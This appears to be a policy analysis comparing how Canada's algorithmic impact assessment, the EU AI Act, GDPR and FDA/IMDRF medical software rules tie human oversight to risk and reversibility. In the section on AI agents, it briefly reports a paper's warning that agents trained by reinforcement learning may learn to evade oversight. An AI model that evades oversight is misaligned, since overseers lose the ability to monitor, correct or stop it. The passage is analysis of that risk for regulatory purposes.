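A system that scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is in Level III, so a human must make every final decision. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, where it may make decisions without a human. The same mitigation score moves any system with 86 to 99 risk points from Level III to Level II. It also moves a system with 129 to 149 points from Level IV to Level III, where a human still decides but the department no longer needs the Treasury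 Board's approval.

Another passage on the same page seems to conflict with this, but read strictly, the two are consistent. The Secretariat writes that carrying out the measures required at a given level "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project", and that only a new assessment can change it. That passage covers duties that follow a finished assessment, while the mitigation points come from answers given during one. So a department with a Level III project can't move it to Level II simply by training staff and hiring a reviewer.

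In practice the separation is weak, because the department must complete a second assessment before launch anyway, and some of the mitigation questions cover things that the directive itself requires. In one published assessment, discussed below, the department earned 2 points for having a process for challenging decisions, 2 for letting staff override the system and 1 for logging the overrides. Human oversight can therefore help a department earn the deduction that removes its duty to have a human decide. This circularity is milder than the one that would arise from combining Singapore's two frameworks, because at those values overrides supply only 3 of the 62 points, and a department would also need good answers on data quality and privacy.

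### Two published assessments

Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, generates about 300,000 recalculations a year, mostly because of new information about claims. During the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine learning model for reducing the backlog on terminated or dormant claims. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the cases where the model predicts no change, and officers can concentrate on the others. The system scored 30 points, which put it in Level I.

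Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses software to sort applications. IRCC (2022) announced that it would extend its triage tool to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists that tool at Level II. A similar pair of tools for work permit applications from inside Canada is also at Level II. These two tools approve the eligibility of routine applicants and send complicated cases to officers. They use rules that staff wrote and no machine learning. They scored 52 points, which IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) breaks down by question.

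Both departments used an older version of the questionnaire. The points for some of their answers were:

| Question | Employment Insurance recalculation | Work permit triage |
|---|---|---|
| Are the effects reversible? | 1 (reversible) | 1 (reversible) |
| How long do they last? | 1 (brief) | 2 (months, some longer) |
| Are the stakes very high? | 0 (no) | 4 (yes) |
| Does the system exercise judgment or discretion? | 0 (no) | 4 (yes) |
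| Did another part of the organisation develop it? | 0 (no) | 4 (yes) |
| Does it connect to other IT systems? | 4 (yes) | 4 (yes) |
| Does it use several sources of data? | 4 (yes) | 4 (yes) |
| All other questions | 20 | 29 |
| Total | 30 | 52 |

The two systems' scores differ by 22 points, of which one comes from the duration of the effects and none from reversibility. For the Employment Insurance model, connecting to other IT systems added four times as many points as the answer on reversibility, and 18 of its 30 points came from questions about data.

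Weighting data so heavily has some justification. Personal information can leak, and software that draws on several databases has more ways to fail, so the data questions help estimate the probability of harm. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. But the questionnaire adds points for probability and harm instead of multiplying them, so a low score on the data questions can offset a high score for the seriousness of the decision.

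### Where an irreversible decision can land

The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists four possible answers on reversibility (reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse and irreversible) but not the points each one scores. In the two assessments' answers on duration, effects lasting months score one point more than brief ones. If the reversibility answers also rise by one point each, starting from 1, "irreversible" is worth 4 points.

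Changing that one answer to "irreversible" would raise the Employment Insurance model's total from 30 to 33, which is 20% of today's maximum and still well inside Level I. Making the effects perpetual as well would bring it to about 36, or 21%. The model would stay in Level I even if "irreversible" were worth 13 points instead of the estimated 4. An irreversible decision can therefore fall in Level I, where the system may decide alone and whose effects the 2023 directive describes as reversible and brief.

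The 20 impact questions can add at most 52 points, even if every answer is the worst possible, including very high impact on people's rights and health. That is 31% of the maximum score, which is only Level II. A system needs more than 30 points from other areas before a human has to decide. The work permit tools got 32 points outside the impact area, so even if IRCC had given the worst answer to every impact question, their total would have been at most 84, just under 50%. These calculations apply the current scale to old answers. The newer questionnaire asks more about the system and its algorithm, so an actual reassessment could produce a higher score.

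The scoring can also assign too high a level. The questions on data, the project and the system are together worth 94 points, or 56% of the total, so software could reach Level III on those alone even if its decisions were quick and easy to reverse.

Serious decisions about people usually involve personal data and public scrutiny, which raise the score, so serious and irreversible decisions may rarely score low. The directive relies on that correlation, though, to bring irreversible decisions to a human. A more direct rule would place any system with irreversible effects in Level III or above, regardless of the other answers. But the level would then depend on one answer from the department that wants to use the system, and the department would have a strong reason to choose "difficult to reverse" instead of "irreversible".

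The 2024 draft's descriptions of the impact levels more accurately reflect what the questionnaire measures. The 2023 text describes each level by its impact, with a sentence on how reversible and lasting the effects often are. The draft's descriptions are longer and also cover the people affected, the type of technology and the sensitivity of the data. Because reversibility is now one factor among several, the directive's link between reversibility and human involvement is looser than the 2023 wording suggests.

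Uncertainty also lowers the score, because the Secretariat tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that doesn't know whether it could undo a harm would therefore answer "reversible". Under Sunstein's precautionary principle, that uncertainty would be a reason for more caution.

### What "reversible" meant in the two cases

An underpaid benefit is reversible in that the government can pay the difference later. Employment and Social Development Canada says the worst case is a claimant who should get a higher rate but whose recalculation the model classes as "no change". The department reports that the model identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, but doesn't say how many of the model's mistakes are underpayments.

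The claimant gets the money only if somebody notices the error. Officers make random spot checks on cases where the model predicts no change, and they recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But these are terminated or dormant claims, so many claimants have little reason to ask. The Level I rules at the time also did not require the department to tell them that it was using an automated system. In terms of the invoice example, the error is easy to correct but may be unlikely to be noticed, and the questionnaire's answer on reversibility accounts only for how easy it is to correct. The 2024 draft would help a little by requiring a plain-language notice at every level.

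IRCC called the effects of a work permit decision reversible because refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and can go to the Federal Court, and because it approves many people it previously refused. This is a generous reading, since a person who loses a job while waiting may not get it back. However, IRCC adds that its tools can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. They can only find that a routine applicant is eligible, after which an officer checks for other obstacles, such as security concerns, and makes the final decision. The overseas visa tool works much the same way, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

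This arrangement matches oversight to stakes more closely than Level II requires. The directive would let the software decide alone, but IRCC automates only a favourable step. Officers make every refusal, where a mistake could lose the applicant a job. If the software wrongly finds someone eligible, an officer still sees the file before IRCC issues the permit. IRCC also checks afterwards whether officers would reach the same eligibility findings as the tools.

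In Canada, the impact level determines how much human involvement a system needs, but human involvement also helps determine the level. The questionnaire asks whether automation is full or partial. IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, but it rated the impact on people's rights, wellbeing and economic interests as "little to no impact", explaining that the tools never refuse anyone. It had judged the stakes by the whole decision and the impact by the software's part in it.

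The directive requires departments to update the assessment whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. This guards against a serious loophole, in which IRCC would use its current Level II rating to remove the officers. With no officer in the process, the department could no longer give the same reasons for its low ratings. But the arithmetic above suggests that honest new answers might still leave the tools in Level II.

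### Self-assessment and compliance

The scheme relies on departments to grade their own projects, and the published answers vary in quality. Employment and Social Development Canada answered that its recalculation model connects to other IT systems, which added 4 risk points. Later on the same form, it answered that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other, which earned a mitigation point. To explain why the effects were reversible and brief, the department gave a paragraph about easing officers' workload, and it used the same paragraph to justify its ratings on rights and on dignity and privacy.

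Similar projects can also get different answers to the same question. The department said that the recalculation model was not in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which scored 0 points. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another Employment Insurance project lists a "yes" to that question, which scored 3. Neither discrepancy would move the recalculation model out of Level I, but 3 points would matter to a system near the boundary between levels.

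Outside review is supposed to catch such problems, but for the visa triage it came too early. IRCC's public *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for the system includes a review that the National Research Council prepared in 2018, the year before the directive took effect. IRCC acknowledges there that the review does not cover all the directive's questions. Members of Parliament have also asked about enforcement. The question that prompted IRCC's 2023 reply was whether anyone had found the department in breach of the directive, and with what consequences.

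The advocacy group AIGS Canada makes a broader criticism in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The group wants safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. This looks excessive for a model that sorts benefit claims, but a safety case would address one weakness of the questionnaire, because the department would have to show why an error is reversible rather than tick a box.

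The government has revised the scheme several times. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the team in charge calls it a work in progress. The 2023 directive requires departments to publish assessments and summaries of expert reviews before a system goes live, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2022) had proposed in a consultation paper. The Secretariat has since written a guide to completing the questionnaire, meant to make answers better and more consistent (*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*).

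The spring 2025 questionnaire drops the yes-or-no question about very high stakes, which had been worth 4 points, and adds one about the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or, like the underpaid claimant, overlooks. It also asks for the risks and mitigations behind the answers on reversibility and duration, although a department could still respond with a paragraph about its backlog.

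The 2024 draft of the directive goes further on compliance. Expert reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the system. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to correct problems. Before launch, they would also send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive, and the Secretariat would monitor how departments carry out the policy. However, a senior official in the same department would approve that summary. The draft also leaves out the 2023 section on the consequences of non-compliance, which mostly referred departments to a separate government-wide framework.

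## The European Union's AI Act

Canada's directive scores each project, whereas the European Union's AI Act works mainly from a list. Lawmakers named the uses of AI that they considered dangerous, and a system made for one of those uses must be open to human oversight unless it qualifies for an exemption. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies as well as public bodies, but its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It has four broad categories:

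| Category | Examples | Human oversight under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, inferring emotions at work, making sexual images of real people without their consent | Makes no difference, because the practice stays illegal |
| High-risk systems | Ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers, prioritising emergency calls | Required |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfake generators | Not required |
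| Everything else | Spam filters, film recommendations | Not required |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added the ban on sexual images and a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. Transparency duties require telling people that they are dealing with a machine or marking generated content, and they can also apply to high-risk systems.

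### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Under the first, which concerns product safety, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices or lifts, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendments clarify that a component used only for convenience or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody.

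The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the uses named under each heading count. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker declares in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is still high-risk if its maker rules out high-risk uses in the terms of service but promotes them in its marketing.

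Article 6(3) then lets some Annex III systems out. A maker may treat its system as not high-risk if the system does one of these things:

- It carries out a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

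These systems are exempt on the reasoning that they do not materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from personal data, for example by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work.

### Classifying two recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives recruiters a ranked list of applicants. Its lawyers could work through the Act as follows.

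1. Is it an AI system? The definition covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations. A model that learned from past hiring decisions fits easily.
2. Is it banned? Ranking applicants is not. If the software also inferred their emotions from interview videos, it could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work.
3. Is it a product, or part of one, under Annex I? No.
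4. Does Annex III name the use? Yes, because it lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Recruiters may be free to ignore the ranking, but the European Commission considers it enough that the output appreciably influences the decision.
5. Does the exemption apply? No. Ranking people involves a judgment about them, so it is neither narrowly procedural nor merely preparatory. It is also profiling, which rules out the exemption anyway.

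The tool is therefore high-risk. Now suppose the company sells a simpler version that only converts CVs into a common format and files them in a searchable database. This version still handles job applications, but the draft guidelines list an almost identical tool as exempt because it has no material effect on who gets the job. The company must write down why it considers the tool exempt before the launch and register it in an EU database, but it doesn't have to provide for human oversight.

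The formatter would probably lose the exemption just by labelling CVs "useful" or "less useful". Connecting it to a ranking tool would probably have the same effect, because the European Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system, including AI agents that work together. An employer who turned the formatter into a ranking tool would take on the maker's legal duties.

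Exempt tools can still do harm. If a résumé formatter drops the last five years of someone's work history, the recruiter may reject a strong applicant, and neither is likely to discover the error. The applicant loses as much as they would from a bad ranking, and the mistake may be harder to notice. The Act exempts the formatter because of the kind of task it performs, which is only a rough guide to how much damage its errors cause.

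### Whether adding a person changes the category

A maker cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission interprets Annex III as covering a use regardless of human involvement, because that involvement changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. Oversight requirements follow from the classification, which avoids most of the circularity in Canada's questionnaire, where oversight measures can help to lower the level a system is assigned.

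What people do before or after an AI system runs can help exempt it from the high-risk category by showing that the system's own task is minor. In one example from the European Commission's draft guidelines, a human proctor watching an online exam suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission counts this as improving a completed human activity, so the system is exempt. A system that analysed the same behaviour and flagged the student itself would be high-risk.

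This example is hard to defend. A proctor's suspicion is not a completed assessment, and a report that confirms it may well determine what happens to the student. Judging from someone's behaviour whether they are cheating also looks like profiling, which should rule out the exemption.

### What overseers must be able to do

Once a system is high-risk, its maker has to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The maker can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

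- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act rarely requires anyone to use these abilities on a particular decision. With one exception for biometrics, Article 14 does not require a person to approve a system's decision before it takes effect. Under this article alone, a bank could let a high-risk system refuse loans by itself, provided that trained staff could monitor, overrule and stop it. Canada's directive is stricter at its upper two levels, where a human must make every final decision.

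It is also difficult to tell whether a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two methods. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that somebody has warned the overseer about automation bias. This is cheap but may show little about whether the oversight works. Researchers could instead ask overseers to monitor the system for a set period, and record whether the overseers detect and correctly overrule its errors. That takes money and expertise, and the results may not apply to other workplaces.

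In the invoice example, the checklist shows that the company has a clerk, while the experiment measures the clerk's catch rate. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

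An employer using the CV ranking tool would also have to tell applicants about it. But Article 26 leaves the employer to decide how to organise its staff, and sets no minimum time for reviewing each application and no maximum number of applications for each recruiter. A recruiter with 2,000 applications to review by Friday will overrule very few rankings.

### The two-person check

The biometric exception concerns remote identification, in which software compares people's faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. This category excludes an airport gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, but includes one that also searches a criminal database for the face.

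Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. If two people would each wrongly confirm half of the false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only a quarter of the false matches would pass both checks. The real figure is probably higher, because both people compare the same photographs and a close resemblance can fool them both.

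EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. False matches in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception applies where the stakes are highest. It is not limited to urgent cases where there is a case for speed, such as when a suspect is about to board a train.

Article 26 restricts how police may use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect. They generally need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. They also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

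### Where the Act mentions reversibility

Reversibility appears mainly in Article 7, which lets the Commission add new uses to Annex III. Before adding one, the Commission must consider the criteria in Article 7(2), including how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. But the same clause provides that outcomes with an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Arguably, this covers a benefit that the state unlawfully refuses and repays a month later, as well as a death. Because Annex III exists to prevent such adverse effects, reversibility can hardly ever be a reason to leave a use off the list.

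Another criterion in Article 7(2) is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. Human involvement can therefore influence which uses lawmakers put on the list, but not how a particular system is classified under a use already listed.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse a system's output, but it does not mention reversibility as a reason for more oversight. Article 60 is stricter with companies that test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before launch. They must make sure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The Act sets no equivalent condition once the system is on the market.

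Annex III lists systems that score borrowers and systems that prioritise emergency calls as high-risk, and overseers of both need the same five abilities. A bank can often correct a wrongly refused loan the following week, but a patient whose heart attack is put at the back of the queue may die before anyone looks at the case again. This difference in reversibility matters only to the extent that the maker considers it when deciding what oversight is commensurate with the "risks" and the "context of use". The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a maker should count permanence as part of severity, but no rule specifies how much extra oversight permanent harm requires.

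That flexibility has advantages. A dispatcher who watches the emergency queue and can move a call up might prevent more deaths than one who has to approve every ranking while patients wait.

### Agents that take irreversible actions

The reversibility problem is worse for AI agents, because pressing a stop button does not undo what an agent has already done. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the Act has no separate legal category for agents, and that its Article 14 duties apply to an agent in a high-risk use as they would to any other system. They argue that any standard based on Article 14 will have to address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps by itself. They also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, may learn to evade oversight.

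On this reading, an agent that rejects job applicants by email needs a person's approval before it sends the rejections, or at least a delay during which somebody can cancel them. Once the emails are sent, the overseer's power to "reverse the output" has little effect. Article 14 does not mention irreversible actions, so this requirement is an inference from its purpose. Nannini and colleagues advise makers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Such an inventory would also show which actions nobody can undo. The researchers conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its maker can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

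The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but largely leaves companies to protect their own money, so many agents that take irreversible actions are not classed as high-risk. The same paper's survey of common agents classes one that screens CVs as high-risk, but not one that processes invoices and triggers payments, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. An invoice agent could therefore send $100,000 to a fraudster without the Act requiring anyone to oversee it.

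### A single threshold in data protection law

Before the AI Act, EU law already regulated automated decisions through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article sets a single threshold, with no tiers above it. Guidance from European data protection authorities treats a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign that an effect is significant, so reversibility can help decide whether a case crosses the threshold.

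Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank that relies on the AI Act to let software refuse loans by itself must still comply with the GDPR.

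The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who approves everything. Under the authorities' guidance, such a person doesn't count, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender would often not know how the score was calculated.

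The ruling's test is how much the human decision depends on the machine, which is stricter than only requiring a human to be present. By the same reasoning, a CV ranking could be an automated decision if recruiters read only the top ten applications.

Britain has since diverged with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act keeps the threshold of legal or similarly significant effects, and defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". But it applies the general restriction only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. An organisation may let software make other decisions if the organisation informs the person and allows them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

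The British reform replaces default human involvement in decisions with human review afterward, and only for people who request it. This suits a wrongly refused phone contract but works less well for a job application, because the employer may have hired someone else before anyone reviews the complaint, and many rejected applicants will never suspect an error.

### The timetable, guidelines and standards

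The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In their 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for generators already on the market |
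| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Act treats older systems leniently. If the CV ranking tool goes on sale before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The amendments extend this exemption to every later copy of the same model. A private employer could therefore buy the tool in 2029 even though its maker never had to design it for human oversight. Software usually changes often, which limits the loophole, but the loophole also gives makers a reason to put off significant improvements.

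The Commission was due to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026 but released the draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

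A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is supposed to turn Article 14 into detailed specifications. Nannini and colleagues report that it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026. The standards bodies had introduced faster procedures and were aiming to finish by the last quarter of the year. The Future Society, a think tank that the paper quotes, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

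### Disputes over the boundary

Companies have found it difficult to tell whether their systems are high-risk. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German appliedAI Institute classed 18% of 106 AI systems used in business as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

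These figures are a poor guide to the number of unclear cases today, because the institute worked from drafts of the Act and its sample did not represent the whole market. The draft guidelines resolve many of these cases with worked examples. Those that remain matter a good deal for human oversight, because the Act applies all of its oversight duties to a system just inside the category and none to one just outside it.

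The Article 6(3) exemption has attracted the most criticism. In September 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the text, more than a hundred civil society groups called on them to remove the exemption. The groups objected that makers would decide for themselves whether the rules applied to them, despite having a financial interest in the answer.

Supporters can reply that without the exemption, software that schedules interviews or acknowledges applications by email could face the same duties as software that picks the candidates. The European Commission says that makers must interpret the exemption narrowly, and that national authorities can reclassify a system and penalise a maker who misclassified it to avoid the rules. The strongest safeguard is probably that the exemption excludes systems that profile people. Most tools that score or rank people do this, so their makers cannot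 use the exemption even if they claim the tool has little influence.

The public register matters because the other safeguards depend on somebody noticing a bad classification. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring exempt systems to register. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the European Parliament and Council kept the requirement but shortened the form. Makers still have to state which condition of Article 6(3) they rely on, but they no longer have to publish a summary of why it applies. A rejected applicant who looks up the software therefore can't check the reasoning, although national authorities can ask to see it.

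## Medical software rules of the FDA and the international regulators' forum

In medical device regulators' best-known scheme for grading software, the grade depends partly on the clinician's role. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a maker can't get its product out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer.

The scheme comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators that includes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), usually known by its document number, N12, sorts medical software into four categories. According to the National Law Review (2014), an FDA official led its working group, which included several industry groups and regulators from seven other countries. N12 covers software that is a medical device in its own right, such as a program that analyses scans, but not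 the software that runs a pacemaker.

### The 2014 grid

N12 combines the state of the patient's condition with the role of the software:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if a person or another device will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by identifying the patients a doctor should see first. It informs care if it offers options or gathers data and its output does not trigger any action in the near term.

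A condition is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration in health. This definition covers irreversible harm, although the word "irreversible" appears only in the definitions of serious and non-serious conditions. In a serious condition, timely treatment is important to mitigate "long term irreversible consequences", or an accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as biopsies. In a non-serious condition, treatment is important but not critical for preventing such consequences.

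Permanent harm can therefore be at stake in both serious and critical conditions, which differ mainly in how much time the user has to reflect on the software's output. A critical condition can be so urgent that the user has none, while a serious one normally leaves enough time to notice a wrong recommendation.

Strokes show how the software's role changes the category. A stroke can come from a clot or a bleed, and a drug that dissolves clots can make a bleed fatal. A hospital might use three tools on the same patient:

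| Tool | Role | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader: reports whether the stroke is a clot or a bleed, so that doctors can treat it at once | Treats or diagnoses | IV |
| Scan sorter: flags scans that look like a stroke, so that a specialist reads them first | Drives care | III |
| Record finder: collects earlier scans and reports for a neurologist to consult | Informs care | II |

The scan reader is one of N12's examples, and the placement of the other two follows from its definitions. The patient is in equal danger in all three cases.

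### How a clinician lowers the category

Under Canada's directive, the level determines whether a human must be involved. In N12, human involvement is one of the facts that determine the category. Each step right or down in the grid lowers the category by one until it reaches I, so leaving more of the decision to a clinician counts as much as using the software for a less dangerous disease. The reasoning is that a clinician between the software and the patient can stop an error. Using the grid means assuming, without having to measure it, that the clerk in the invoice example has a useful catch rate.

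From left to right, the columns differ in how directly the software's output leads to treatment, not simply in whether a person is present. Even when the software is in Category IV, a doctor gives the clot-dissolving drug, but does so quickly and largely based on the software's output.

N12 also treats a serious condition as critical if patients or other lay users rely on the software without professional support. The rule is sensible, but the forum doesn't seem to apply it consistently. It places a program that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients in Category II because it considers the treatment not normally time-critical. If patients use the program by themselves, N12's rule should move it to Category III. The FDA now describes an almost identical calculator as supporting time-critical decisions.

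N12 attaches no duties to its categories, and the forum states that they are not a regulatory classification. The grid is therefore not circular by itself, whereas Singapore's two frameworks would be if a regulator combined them. The category depends on the intended purpose the maker declares, as it does under the AI Act, so companies have a reason to describe their products as merely informative.

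### The FDA's own classes

People often confuse the forum's four categories with the FDA's three device classes, partly because both use Roman numerals and the FDA reproduces the grid on its website. The classes have legal force and cover every kind of device:

| FDA class | Risk | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low, such as bandages | Mostly no review before sale |
| II | Moderate | 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market |
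| III | High, such as pacemakers | Premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective |

The maker of a new type of low- or moderate-risk device with no existing equivalent can submit a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, later devices of the same type can use 510(k) clearance.

A Category III product isn't necessarily a Class III device. Muoio's *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* mentions Viz.AI, a stroke tool that highlights scans for attention and received De Novo authorisation. The grid would put it in Category III because it works like the scan sorter, but the FDA put it in Class II.

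The FDA still refers software makers to N12 for advice on risk, but it now uses the forum's work less consistently. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the agency withdrew the guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software that it had adopted from the forum in 2017.

### Software that the FDA does not review

A clinician's involvement makes a bigger legal difference under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. This law excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so its maker can sell it without FDA review. The software has to meet four criteria:

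1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives them recommendations. Software that advises patients remains a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

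The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. It is non-binding guidance, revised on 6 January 2026 and corrected slightly on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the corrected text. The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm and what data they used. It also recommends that the output warn the clinician about missing or unexpected patient information.

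In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. The scan reader and the scan sorter already fail the first criterion because they analyse images. A program that uses only the radiologist's written findings to indicate whether to send a patient to a major stroke centre is still a device, because the decision is urgent and the program gives a specific directive. The record finder could qualify for the exclusion if doctors don't use it to make emergency decisions.

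Apart from urgency, the stakes have little effect on whether a program counts as a device. In the FDA's examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can fall outside the definition if the oncologist can see the studies behind the ranking. A program that diagnoses sinus infections from the sound of a cough is a device, because it analyses a signal. Yet a patient given the wrong chemotherapy drug could lose months when they have little time left, whereas most sinus infections clear up by themselves. The law relies on the oncologist to catch the error, so the quality of that review is very important.

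Whether the FDA reviews a product can depend solely on what information the product gives the clinician. For example, a program that ranks treatments for depression counts as a device because it doesn't give the psychiatrist the full studies or show which ones best match the patient. If the maker added that information and the relevant drug warnings, the same program might not need FDA review.

The 2026 revision also relaxed the treatment of software that makes a single recommendation. Such software generally fails the third criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy covers a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. A clinician given a single answer has less to compare than one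 given a list, and so is probably more likely to accept a wrong answer.

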